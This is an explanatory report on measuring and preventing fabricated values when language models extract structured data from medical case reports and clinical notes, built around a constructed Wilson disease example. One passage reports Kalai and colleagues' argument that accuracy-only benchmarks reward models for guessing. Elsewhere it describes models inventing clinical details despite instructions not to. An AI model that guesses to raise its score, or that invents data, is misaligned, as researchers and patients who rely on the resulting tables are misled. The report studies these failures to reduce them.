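# Preventing Fabricated Data When Language Models Extract Medical Information from Case Reports

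## Case reports, structured extraction and why models invent details

Structured extraction turns a medical text into a table. Each detail, such as the patient's age, drug or laboratory results, goes in its own column, so that a computer can compare patients whom different doctors described in different words. Researchers used to do this by hand, but many now use a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The models are quick and usually get the stated facts right, but they occasionally enter a value that nothing in the source text supports. These fabricated values tend to be believable. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that medical errors of this kind use correct clinical vocabulary and appear logical, so it often takes an expert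 to spot them.

### What case reports contain and why researchers pool them

A case report is a published narrative of one patient's presentation, diagnosis, treatment and outcome. *CaseReportBench* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on such reports, lists the usual order as title, abstract, introduction, case presentation, discussion, conclusion and references. Most of the information about the patient is in the case presentation. The introduction and discussion tend to cover the disease in general and other doctors' patients, so extracting data from the whole article risks attributing those details to the patient in the report.

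The CARE guidelines, a checklist for authors, call for patient information, clinical findings, a timeline, diagnostic assessment, treatment, and follow-up with outcome (Taha and Abuawwad, 2025, *Integrating case reports into systematic reviews*). Even a report that follows the checklist leaves a lot out. *Writing a Case Report or Case Series*, a guide for clinicians, advises including enough for readers to follow the case, but not every possible detail. How much is missing depends on the question. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, found that only 52% of 584 real case reports had enough information to place the patient in a risk category on a standard clinical score. For HEART, a score for chest pain, the figure was 13%.

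A single case report is weak evidence. Taha and Abuawwad place case reports at levels IV to V of the usual evidence hierarchies, near the bottom, because they have no control group and their authors may be tempted to describe the extraordinary findings and skip the common ones. But case reports have long helped doctors detect adverse drug reactions, and Smith (2008) pointed out in *Why do we need Cases Journal?* that every new disease begins with a single case. Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver, brain and other organs, is an example. *Sixty years of the first studies by Horácio Martins Canelas* traces descriptions of the disease back to a case report of 1861. Kayser described a greenish-brown ring around the cornea of a 23-year-old man in 1902, and Kinnier Wilson's classic work a decade later included four of his own patients.

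For rare diseases, there may never be much better evidence than case reports. Randomized trials in rare liver diseases are practically non-existent, according to *Generating evidence for diagnosis and therapy of RarE LIVEr disease*, while case reports and small series are plentiful. Researchers therefore pool them. *Systematic quantitative modeling of the natural history of Aicardi syndrome* reconstructed the course of that very rare disorder from 245 published cases. Pooled reports can also suggest findings that larger studies later confirm. Taha and Abuawwad describe a review of case reports that linked Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, to AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in particular. Later cohort studies, taken together, put the risk at 2.4 times that of the mRNA vaccines.

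Extracting data by hand limits how many case reports can be covered. Paek, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models and Case Reports*, used a language model to extract every clinical feature from 50 case reports of Fabry disease, a rare genetic disorder. It extracted 286 features per report on average, or about 14,300 cells for one disease. Zhang, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *CaseReportCollective*, used a language model to structure 85,961 open-access case reports from 37 years, too many for anyone to reread in full.

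### Forms and hospital notes

Unlike a case report, a case report form is a data sheet that staff fill in for each patient in a clinical study. *Case Report Form (CRF)*, a glossary entry from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, cites the international trial guidance, under which the form records what the study protocol requires on each participant. The study's designers choose the items in advance, and if one is missing, staff can often go back and ask. If a case report omits a detail, the reader can only write to the authors.

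A language model doing extraction fills in a form of this kind from a text written for another purpose. Most of the form will stay empty. In *Converting Annotated Clinical Cases into Structured Case Report Forms*, Ferrazzi, Lavelli and Magnini (2025) examined 200 pairs of clinical notes and completed forms from an Italian hospital and found that about 90% of the items were blank.

Hospital staff write notes in a hurry for colleagues who know the patient, with abbreviations, misspellings and half-sentences, whereas a case report is edited prose for strangers. One note printed by Ferrazzi and colleagues covers a night-time attack of breathlessness, a hip problem, vaccinations and a list of drugs in a few lines. The accompanying form, meant as an example of correct completion, marks "history of diabetes" as yes, although the note never mentions diabetes and the evidence for it is a prescription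 for metformin, a diabetes drug. Most physicians would draw the same conclusion, and it is probably right, but the form records it as though the note stated it. A project therefore has to decide beforehand whether such inferences count.

### A constructed example

A field is one item to be extracted, such as age or drug dose. The schema lists the fields, with the type and permitted values of each. For example, age must be a number, and fever must be "present", "absent" or "not reported". Most projects ask for the result in JSON, a text format of named fields and values that programs can read. The prompt is the text the model receives, normally the instructions and the case report. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

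The following text is constructed, not a real patient, and serves as the running example:

> A 34-year-old woman presented with three weeks of fatigue and dark urine. She denied fever. Her brother had died of liver failure at 19. ALT was 412 U/L and ceruloplasmin was low. She started penicillamine and improved.

ALT is a liver enzyme that rises in the blood when liver cells are damaged, and ceruloplasmin is the blood's main copper-carrying protein. A physician will think of Wilson disease at once, but background knowledge about the disease does not belong in the table. The disorder is recessive, so a sibling may well have it too, and penicillamine, which binds copper, is one of its standard treatments, as *Eye Involvement in Wilson's Disease* explains. The same review describes the Kayser-Fleischer ring, a deposit of copper in the cornea, as typical of the disease and one of its diagnostic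 criteria.

| Field | Correct answer | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex | 34 years, female | stated |
| Symptoms, duration | fatigue and dark urine, 3 weeks | stated |
| Fever | absent | "She denied fever" |
| Liver failure (patient) | not reported | only the brother's appears |
| Brother's death | liver failure, at 19 | stated |
| Brother's diagnosis | not reported | no underlying disease named |
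| ALT | 412 U/L | stated |
| Ceruloplasmin | low; number not reported | "low" |
| Kayser-Fleischer rings | not reported | no eye findings |
| Diagnosis | not reported | Wilson disease suggested, never stated |
| Drug | penicillamine | stated |
| Penicillamine dose | not reported | no dose given |
| Outcome | improved | stated |

Fever and the rings get different answers because the text treats them differently. In the prompt that *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses for hospital discharge summaries, "yes" needs text that affirms the finding, "no" needs text that denies it, and everything else is "not documented". The prompt describes "not documented" as the most common value for many fields.

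Here is a flawed extraction of the same text, also constructed, with the correct fields left out:

```json
{
  "fever": "not reported",
  "liver_failure": "present",
  "brother_diagnosis": "Wilson disease",
  "ceruloplasmin_mg_dl": 12,
  "kayser_fleischer_rings": "present",
  "diagnosis": "Wilson disease",
  "penicillamine_dose": "250 mg four times daily"
}
```

It reads like a tidy record of a typical patient. Every line is wrong.

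Invented findings about the rings do the most obvious damage. In *The sunflower cataract in Wilson's disease*, a study of 81 patients, all 34 with neurological disease had the rings, but only 19 of the 33 with liver disease did. If a model writes "present" for a woman with fatigue, dark urine and a high ALT, it will be right only a little more than half the time. Suppose a dataset pools 100 reports of liver-type Wilson disease, 60 of them mention the rings, and 35 of those 60 patients had them. If the model writes "present" for the 40 silent reports, the frequency rises from 58% to 75%. A doctor who relied on that figure would put too much weight on clear corneas when ruling the disease out. Adding more reports would not help, because the model's errors all raise the figure.

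No range check would catch the invented ceruloplasmin value, because the study of 81 patients found a mean of about 14 mg/dl, which makes 12 look reasonable. But laboratories and studies define "low" differently. That study gives a normal range starting at 25 mg/dl, while *Long-term effects of a combination of D-penicillamine and zinc salts* used a diagnostic cut-off of 200 mg/l, which is 20 mg/dl. A patient at 22 would be low only by the first study's standard. Replacing the word "low" with a stock number pulls the pooled average towards the textbook value and makes patients look more alike than they are.

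The model infers Wilson disease from the low ceruloplasmin and the penicillamine, so the record becomes circular evidence that Wilson patients have low ceruloplasmin and receive penicillamine. The brother's invented diagnosis adds a second patient to the pool, one who died at 19, which distorts any estimate of survival. Moving his liver failure to his sister makes her appear to have recovered from liver failure on penicillamine, and the invented dose links that recovery to a regimen that nobody recorded. These errors matter more in rare diseases because case reports are often the primary evidence that a new therapy works, as *Agreement between results of meta-analyses from case reports and clinical studies* observes.

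Recording fever as "not reported" when the patient denied it is an error that is easy to miss. It discards a real negative finding, and across many reports it will make fever look more common than it was. Treating an unmentioned finding as absent is at least as harmful. *Natural history of arginase 1 deficiency and the unmet needs of patients* reviewed case reports on a metabolic disorder and found a protein-restricted diet recorded for 68% of patients. Nearly all patients with the disorder need one, so it would be a mistake to assume that the other 32% were untreated. Vera Zúñiga measured a related effect in 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. A system that asked about missing findings put 99.4% of patients in the right risk category, while one that treated them as normal got 91.2% right and rated 8.5% of patients as less urgent than they were.

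### Why a model supplies what the text leaves out

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has already written, and the software picks one of the more likely ones. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* stresses that the model therefore predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

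Suppose a model has just written the field name "kayser_fleischer_rings" and a colon, but the case report doesn't mention the eyes. What the model writes next depends on the instruction to write "not reported" where appropriate, and on what it learned in training from texts in which low ceruloplasmin, liver disease and penicillamine occur together. Such texts usually describe the rings as present. For example, the report by Bekele, Ewnetu and colleagues (2020), in *Wilson's Disease*, on two Ethiopian sisters includes visible rings, low ceruloplasmin and penicillamine. If the association outweighs the instruction, the next token is "present". *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* describes the general problem that the probability of a piece of text influences a model's output even in tasks where it should be irrelevant, such as reversing a list.

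Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a mathematical account of where such inventions come from. They compare two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising whether a given statement is valid, and show that a model which is bad at the second must be bad at the first. With V the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible but false ones, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, the bound is:

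error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

A model can learn to recognise facts that follow a pattern, and it rarely misclassifies them, but one-off facts have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has had only next-word training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The link between Wilson disease and corneal rings is a pattern, whereas the dose that one woman received is a one-off fact. The model can therefore learn what usually accompanies the diagnosis, but that does not determine what happened to this patient. The 20% figure does not carry over to extraction, because the theorem behind it concerns recall from training rather than reading from a supplied document, and because later training reduces the errors.

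Kalai and colleagues argue that later training also has a flaw. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. With a penalty L for errors, a guess raises the expected score only if p is greater than L/(1+L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. On SimpleQA, a quiz of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything, got over three quarters wrong, and still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers who choose models by such scores select for guessing. This problem is easier to avoid in extraction than in a quiz, because "not reported" is often the right answer and a fair test can give full credit for it.

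A model's background knowledge sometimes overrides the text it is given. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when a supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned, except in tasks that needed no knowledge. Copying "412 U/L" is close to that kind of task, but filling in a diagnosis field is not. Models may have even more trouble when a report omits a detail, because there is no passage to counter the learned pattern.

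The clearest clinical demonstration comes from an older model, a 2023 version of GPT-4. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave it the notes from 100 emergency visits and told it not to add anything that wasn't in them. Reviewers found invented content in 42 of the summaries. The most common kind, with 15 instances, was text that filled gaps left when the hospital removed identifying details. The model filled one gap with "headache", and in another it wrote that a patient with migraine had vertigo, probably from a stroke. The next most common kind, with 11 instances, was follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, which the model added because discharge summaries normally contain follow-up plans. The task was summarising rather than extraction, but an empty field can prompt a model to invent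 an entry in much the same way.

*Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a continually updated review, also reports that models tuned on randomized trials invented details a trial would contain when they were given other kinds of study. Newer models still invent details. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) found that general-purpose models kept the patient's story but added to it. Given a case of palpitations and arrhythmia, one model added an enlarged left ventricle, a calcified aortic valve and chronic gastritis.

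Rare diseases make this problem worse. Kim and colleagues note that training data contain little about them and that models lean towards diagnoses the data over-represent. For the constructed patient, this could mean viral hepatitis instead of Wilson disease. Case reports also deliberately describe unusual patients. *CUPCase* (2025), a collection of uncommon cases, describes such cases as valuable because they deviate from the classical picture. A model that fills gaps with the classical picture may lose the unusual details that made the case worth publishing.

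Projects have three main defenses against invented details. The prompt tells the model to leave a field unfilled if the report doesn't mention it, the schema allows unfilled fields, and a medical expert reviews the result. Before the expert's review, software can check that the output fits the schema and that quoted passages occur in the source, or a second model can look for support. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol of a prostate cancer imaging study, combines several of these methods. Its prompt lists every variable with its permitted values, requires an explicit null for anything the document does not mention, and forbids inferring a diagnosis from medication alone. A program then retries once if the JSON is malformed, and checks types, numerical ranges and vocabulary. In the constructed case, the medication rule directly addresses the invented Wilson diagnosis, but the ceruloplasmin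 of 12 would pass all the program's checks.

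## Defining and counting fabricated values

Measuring how often a model invents values like the ceruloplasmin of 12 requires comparing a sample of its entries with the source text. The project team must first decide which errors to count and what to divide the count by. Published studies make these choices differently, and their results can differ widely. In one Italian study, the model filled in about 6% of the fields for which the notes gave no information, yet those entries made up well over half of everything it filled in.

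### Five kinds of error

The constructed case of the 34-year-old woman can illustrate each kind. The unit error is new, and the other four come from the flawed extraction.

| Error | What happens | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated value | nothing in the source supports the value | ceruloplasmin of 12 mg/dl, where the text has only "low" |
| Misattributed value | the value belongs to another person, time, organ or test | the brother's liver failure, entered for the patient |
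| Unsupported inference | a plausible conclusion that the text does not state and the instructions do not allow | the diagnosis of Wilson disease |
| Wrong normalisation | the right fact, converted to the wrong unit or category | "three weeks", entered as 3 in a field that counts days |
| Omission | the extraction leaves out something the text gives | the denied fever, entered as "not reported" |

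The categories in the table can overlap. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), three doctors checked a sample of data that language models had extracted from American hospital discharge summaries. One patient's history listed two hip replacements and then "Stents x2", and the model wrote "Coronary Artery Stents". The doctors labelled this a fabrication because the note gave no location. It could equally count as an unsupported inference, since the note did record stents and the model guessed their location.

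*Dementia-R1* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from misattribution more sharply. Its auditors recorded a fabrication when a note named a cognitive test without a score and the model supplied one. They recorded a misattribution when the model read "GDS" as the Geriatric Depression Scale in a note where it stood for the Global Deterioration Scale. Of 11 errors in 600 notes, three were fabrications and four were misattributions of this kind.

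Whether an inference is an error depends on the instructions. In CaseReportCollective, Zhang and colleagues let the model infer a patient's sex from context, so "nulliparous" (never having given birth) could produce "female". Few people would object to that, but inferring diabetes from metformin, as the Italian example form did, is riskier, and inferring Wilson disease from penicillamine is riskier still. If a project doesn't write down which inferences it allows, each reviewer will apply their own rule.

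Wrong normalisation needs its own category because automatic scoring can count it twice. If the reference answer is "21 days" and the model writes "3 weeks", a program that compares strings records both an omission and a false entry. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) reports that such format and coding mismatches accounted for 147 of 485 apparent omissions and 159 of 608 apparent false entries in data extracted from clinical dictations, even where the clinical content was correct. Counting all 608 as fabrications would have overstated the number of fabrications by at least a third.

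### What studies count as a hallucination

Most papers report "hallucinations" rather than fabricated values, and the term's meaning varies between papers. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models, tasks and definitions all contribute to that range.

The simplest definition compares the extraction with the reference standard, a set of answers made by experts. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for complex structured extraction, counts a hallucination when the reference is empty and the model supplies a value. A program can apply this rule without reading the source. But the rule doesn't distinguish values by where they came from, so it counts the invented corneal rings, the brother's liver failure and the inferred diagnosis alike.

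Other studies also count wrong values as hallucinations in fields that do have an answer. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* gives hallucination rates of 23–25% across four models on reports about the removal of clots from brain arteries. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned the side of the vessel, and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. Excluding those two groups would reduce the rate to roughly 6%, but that would be too low because some of the vessel errors were true inventions, including an artery that the findings never mentioned. A single rate still combines different failures, such as writing "left" for "right" and inventing a result for a test that nobody did.

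Studies differ on whether to count inferences as hallucinations. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026) lists "hypertension", inferred from one raised blood-pressure reading, as a hallucinated entity. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), which evaluates models' written reasoning, defines hallucinations as claims unsupported by the input or medical knowledge. The second definition could allow the Wilson diagnosis, because medical knowledge supports it. That definition is too loose for extraction, though it may be sensible for judging reasoning.

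Studies also differ in the denominator they use. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, found that the model supplied a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases, or 1.2%. The 1,063 cases are all possible combinations of variable and value, including those where the chart contained an answer and this error could not occur. The false-fill rate among fields with no answer in the chart must therefore be higher than 1.2%, but the published figures don't show how much higher.

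Neuse and colleagues describe their rate of 1.2% as roughly in line with earlier work by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. In that work, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from generated clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports. The first rate counts possible values in a database and the second counts sentences in generated notes, so their similarity is coincidental and does not confirm Neuse and colleagues' result.

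### The formulas

Every entry in a form with fixed fields falls into one of five groups. "Absent" counts as a filled value here because it means that the text denies the finding.

| | Model fills the field | Model answers "not reported" |
|---|---|---|
| Text is silent | A | B |
| Text gives the answer | C if right, D if wrong | E |

The main rates follow from these counts:

false-fill rate = A / (A + B)

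fabricated share = A / (A + C + D)

precision = C / (A + C + D)

recall = C / (C + D + E)

accuracy = (B + C) / (A + B + C + D + E)

The false-fill rate measures how often the model fills in a value when it should abstain. Someone about to analyse the data needs the fabricated share, which measures how much of the finished table is fabricated. Precision is the share of filled values that are right, and recall is the share of available answers that the model got right.

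The flawed extraction from the constructed case shows how these measures differ. Each of the 13 rows in the answer table counts as one field, and the ceruloplasmin row refers to the numeric value. The text gives no value for six fields, and the model filled all of them. It got six of the other seven right and omitted the denied fever. The false-fill rate is therefore 6/6, or 100%. The fabricated share is 6/12, or 50%, precision is also 50%, and recall is 6/7, or 86%. Only three of the six false entries are fabricated values in the narrow sense: the ceruloplasmin number, the rings and the dose. Of the other three, one is misattributed and two are unsupported inferences. A and the rates calculated from it include all six, so a person has to read the source to tell the types apart.

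The fabricated share depends heavily on how many fields the text doesn't report. For example, a model might have a false-fill rate of 2%, correctly fill 90% of the available answers and leave the rest blank. If 50 of 100 fields are unreported, it makes 1 false entry and 45 correct ones, so about 2% of the filled values are false. If 90 are unreported, the same model makes 1.8 false entries and 9 correct ones, and the share rises to 17%. Adding dozens of rarely reported fields to a schema therefore makes the resulting table less reliable.

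Some published metrics match these formulas under other names:

- *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) uses a "factual rate", the share of filled fields whose reference is also filled. Subtracting it from 100% gives the fabricated share. The count includes every field in a record that matches nothing in the reference, which would matter for a case series if a model invented an extra patient.
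- Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *RxScribe Bench*, a test on photographs of Indian prescriptions, report the share of absent fields that a model leaves blank. This is 100% minus the false-fill rate.

Somil and colleagues also keep an older "flat rate", false positives divided by all positives, but now prefer to count fabrications in three tiers of severity, because a single rate gives a made-up drug the same weight as a made-up clinic address. The most severe tier covers invented drugs and wrong active ingredients, followed by invented clinical values and then invented administrative details. Severity matters in case reports too, where an invented penicillamine dose could mislead someone about treatment and would usually do more damage than an invented admission date.

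Precision alone can't replace the fabricated share, because misread values lower it too. *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction* does not measure hallucination directly, but treats low precision as a warning sign of it. GPT-4o mini's precision was only 56–60% for HER2, a protein tested to guide breast cancer treatment. The model may have invented results for reports that had none, or misread results that were there, and those two problems would need different fixes.

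Some benchmarks also define precision differently. An unrelated benchmark for business documents, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), counts a correctly blank single-value field as a success in both precision and recall. This rightly rewards abstaining, but on a mostly empty form, the correct blanks dominate both scores. A model can therefore score 92% precision even when most of the values it fills in are false.

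### Why a blank form can score 96%

Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) collected 290 notes from an emergency department in Turin for *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*. Clinicians used the notes to fill in a 134-field form on breathlessness and loss of consciousness. Each field has a fixed list of permitted values that always includes "unknown", which corresponds to "not reported" in this report. Most notes were short (the average was 131 words), and 58 contained no answer for any field.

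Kaczmarek and colleagues then gave the notes to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model received one field at a time, along with the permitted values and the full note. It got 92.0% of the fields right, which is lower than the 96.3% that a program gets by answering "unknown" for every field.

Judged by accuracy, then, the best system is the one that extracts nothing. The paper also breaks the answers down by whether the clinicians had marked the field "unknown":

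| Share of all fields | Clinicians: "unknown" | Clinicians: another value |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 90.42% | 1.57% |
| Model wrong | 5.96% | 2.05% |
| Total | 96.38% | 3.62% |

The model always returned a permitted value, so any wrong answer in the first column must be a filled-in value. The false-fill rate is therefore 5.96/96.38, or about 6.2%.

The fabricated share is between 62% and 79%. It can't be calculated exactly because the 2.05% in the second column combines wrong values with fields that the model wrongly left "unknown". If all of these fields were left "unknown", the model filled 5.96 + 1.57 = 7.53% of the fields, and 79% of those entries were false fills. If all of them held wrong values, the model filled 9.58% of the fields, and 62% of those entries were false fills.

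In an average note, the clinicians found about 5 answers among the 134 fields. The model got 2 of them right and filled about 8 fields that should have stayed empty. Recall is 1.57/3.62, or 43%, and precision among the filled values is between 16% and 21%. The paper's precision of 56% is an average over the possible values of each field, including "unknown", which the model almost always gets right.

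In the table reported by Kaczmarek and colleagues, the model filled in at least twice as many fields as the clinicians did. It answered "unknown" in between 90.4% and 92.5% of fields, compared with 96.4% for the clinicians. The paper calls the model's behaviour cautious because it favours "unknown", but it was cautious only in the sense that it missed or got wrong more than half of the real answers, and it also invented several others per note. Readers who see only the word "cautious" might conclude that the model should be pushed to answer more often, which would probably make the results worse.

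These derived rates don't separate invented findings from invented denials, and on a form with many yes/no questions, some of the false fills may be "no" for symptoms that the note never mentions. The clinicians may also have missed some answers, which would have been recorded as "unknown" because every field they left unmarked got that value by default. If they missed an answer in just 1% of the "unknown" fields and the model found all of those answers, about 16% of its apparent false fills would be correct.

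*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study in radiation oncology, found through manual review that about 7.5% of the routinely collected reference values were wrong. When a measured error rate is close to the error rate of the reference, somebody has to recheck the disputed entries against the source.

A larger follow-up had the same problem with accuracy. *eCREAM-MedCorpus* (Labruna, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026) tested two 27-billion-parameter models on 857 notes, using a form with 132 fields. Always answering "unknown" scored 97.8%, while the best model configuration scored 97.5%.

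Labruna and colleagues therefore rely on macro-F1. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R). The macro version calculates F1 separately for each possible value and averages the results, so a rare "yes" counts as much as a common "unknown". On this measure the blank form scored 0.40 and the best model 0.70. Macro-F1 shows that the models find real information, but not how many of the filled values are false, so it complements the fabricated share but doesn't replace it.

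When a paper gives only accuracy, a reader can still put limits on the false-fill rate. Let s be the share of silent fields and a the accuracy. The errors make up 1 − a of all fields, and at most 1 − s can lie in fields that have an answer. The rest must be false fills:

(s − a) / s ≤ false-fill rate ≤ (1 − a) / s

For the weakest configuration that Labruna and colleagues tested, which had an accuracy of 86.1%, this gives 12–14% of silent fields filled, provided that the wrong answers were filled values and not malformed output. For the configuration with the best macro-F1, which had an accuracy of 97.1%, it gives 0.7–3%. By these estimates, the weaker configuration fills silent fields at least four times as often, although the two accuracies differ by only 11 percentage points.

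Competition organisers can discourage blank forms by penalising empty values as well as unsupported ones. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a 2026 contest on a 134-field form for breathlessness, in which the official scoring penalised both.

### What CaseReportCollective measured

Those forms came from hospital notes. The largest dataset of published case reports with an error figure is CaseReportCollective, which contains 85,961 reports. Its error figure is easy to misread.

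Zhang and colleagues asked a model to extract the medical condition from each report's title. A student under medical oversight then compared 400 randomly chosen extracted conditions with their titles and judged 19 (4.75%) to be hallucinated. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method explained below, is about 3.1% to 7.3%.

The label covered topics that were unrelated to the title, were too general, or named a procedure instead of a disease. By the definitions used here, several of these would be wrong categories rather than fabricated values. The rate of fabricated values is therefore probably lower than 4.75%, but the paper doesn't report how much lower.

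More importantly, the figure concerns titles. A title is a single line and nearly always names the condition, so the model rarely has a gap to fill. The dataset's 14 clinical categories, such as heart findings, laboratory results and history, come from the full text, which averages almost 3,500 words and leaves many details open. The 4.75% says nothing about how often the model invented a blood pressure. (CaseReportBench, the related benchmark, has its own hallucination score.)

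For the clinical categories, Zhang and colleagues used two automatic comparisons with the source text. The mean exact-match score was 0.59, so on average about four in ten extracted strings did not appear word for word in the report, although the model had instructions to copy. Many of these strings may be harmless, because the pipeline joined labels to values, as in "blood pressure: 120/80 mmHg", and a report may well phrase that differently.

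The second measure, the token set ratio, averaged 87%. It splits the report and the extraction into words and finds the ones they share. It then compares the shared words with the full word lists, character by character, and keeps the best match. If every word of the extraction occurs anywhere in the report, the score is 100%, regardless of the words' order or whom they describe.

The constructed case shows why a high score is weak evidence. "Liver failure", entered for the patient, scores 100% because both words are in the sentence about her brother. The invented value "Ceruloplasmin: 12" scores about 90% because the long word matches and only two characters don't, while "3 weeks", a correct version of "three weeks", scores only about 83%.

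An average of 87% therefore means that the model mostly used words from the report. A model that wrote about something else would score lower. The average doesn't show whether the numbers are right or belong to the patient. Low scores are more useful than high ones because they can help a reviewer decide which entries to read first.

### How many values to check

Projects can rarely check every value, so they check a sample and estimate the fabrication rate from it. Finding no fabricated values in the sample doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none in n independent values is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a reviewer compares 100 randomly chosen filled values with the source and finds none fabricated, the true rate could still be as high as about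 3%. With 300 values, the limit falls to about 1%. The 50 Fabry disease reports that Paek and colleagues processed yielded about 14,300 cells, so a 3% rate would mean about 430 fabricated values.

If the reviewer does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range even when they are rare. With p̂ the observed rate, n the number of values checked and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

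[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This method gives the range of 3.1–7.3% for CaseReportCollective. For *Dementia-R1*, it gives 1.0–3.3% for the 11 errors in 600 notes and 0.2–1.5% for the three that were fabrications. The *Dementia-R1* auditors started with 200 notes, then enlarged the sample to check that their first estimate wasn't due to sample size.

To plan a sample size, one can guess the rate p, choose an acceptable margin of error d, and calculate n = z²p(1 − p)/d². Schwethelm and colleagues assumed an accuracy of 80% and wanted a margin of 6 percentage points, which gave 171 cases for each section of the discharge summary. That margin would be useless for a fabrication rate of around 5%, because it is larger than the rate itself. To estimate such a rate to within 2 points, a project needs about 460 values.

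All of this assumes that errors are independent, and they usually aren't. A long report that describes several relatives, or one whose laboratory table was damaged in conversion to text, may produce five errors while others produce none. In Schwethelm and colleagues' data, items in the past medical history section were 95.2% accurate, and each history had about 12 of them. If the errors had been scattered at random, only about 54% of histories would have been free of errors, but 72.8% were. Differences in the length of histories explain some of the gap, but it also suggests that errors cluster in certain patients' records.

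Errors in the same report tend to be correlated, so ten values from one report carry less information than ten values from ten reports. A common approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of values checked per report and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. With ρ = 0.1, checking 10 values in each of 30 reports gives as much information as about 158 independent values, while checking 3 values in each of 100 reports gives as much as 250. Both plans check 300 values. The second takes longer because the reviewer has to read more reports, but it gives a more precise estimate.

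Schwethelm and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap. A computer draws 171 cases at random from the 171 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the accuracy. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the computer draws whole cases, the interval accounts for the clustering.

Filled and empty fields need separate samples. Suppose an extraction has 10,000 fields, of which the model filled 1,000. A random sample of 600 fields would contain only about 60 filled values, and if 5% of those were fabricated, the reviewer would find about three. It is better to check 300 filled and 300 empty fields. If 15 of the filled fields have no basis in the text and 6 of the empty ones should have had an answer, then 5% of filled values are fabricated, which suggests that the full table contains about 50 fabricated values and 180 omissions. The fields with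 no answer in the text are then the 50 falsely filled ones and 8,820 of the empty ones, so the false-fill rate is 50/8,870, or about 0.6%. Pooling the two samples without weighting them would give the wrong rate, because filled fields make up half of the combined sample but only a tenth of the table.

The sample of empty fields is needed to detect omissions, even though a blank can't be a fabricated value. A project that checks only filled values can improve its results by making the model abstain more often, and nobody will notice the missing values. Schwethelm and colleagues found 231 omissions and only 14 fabrications in 13,744 judgments. Their task was to list everything in the text instead of answering a fixed set of questions, so it had no correctly empty fields, and a false-fill rate can't be calculated.

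An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in one field. If a reviewer checks 100 values spread evenly over 13 fields, only about eight of them will be drug doses. Even if all eight are correct, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 31% for doses. If the dataset is being built mainly for its dose values, they need to be checked in a separate, larger sample.

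## Choosing the text, the fields and the permitted answers

The share of fabricated values in the finished table grows with the number of fields that the source text does not answer. A project team can influence this share before running any model by choosing which parts of a case report the model receives, which questions go into the schema and which answers are allowed. A good prompt may not make up for a bad choice. In one experiment, four of six models guessed despite an explicit instruction not to when the schema did not allow the answer "not reported".

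### Abstract or full text

Abstracts are short and free, so large projects often use them. Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction*, had a model extract 53 fields from 24,577 abstracts of case reports on sarcomas, which are rare cancers of bone and soft tissue. The model found the patient's sex in 81% of the abstracts, but the size of the tumour in only 10% and the total radiation dose in 2%. The model may have missed some of these details, since nobody checked the empty answers, but an abstract has little room for them. *The textual characteristics of traditional and Open Access scientific journals are similar* cites earlier work on molecular biology papers, in which more than half of the information was only in the body. If a schema designed for full articles is used on abstracts, the text will lack the answers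 to many more fields, which raises the share of extracted values that are fabricated even if the model's false-fill rate stays the same.

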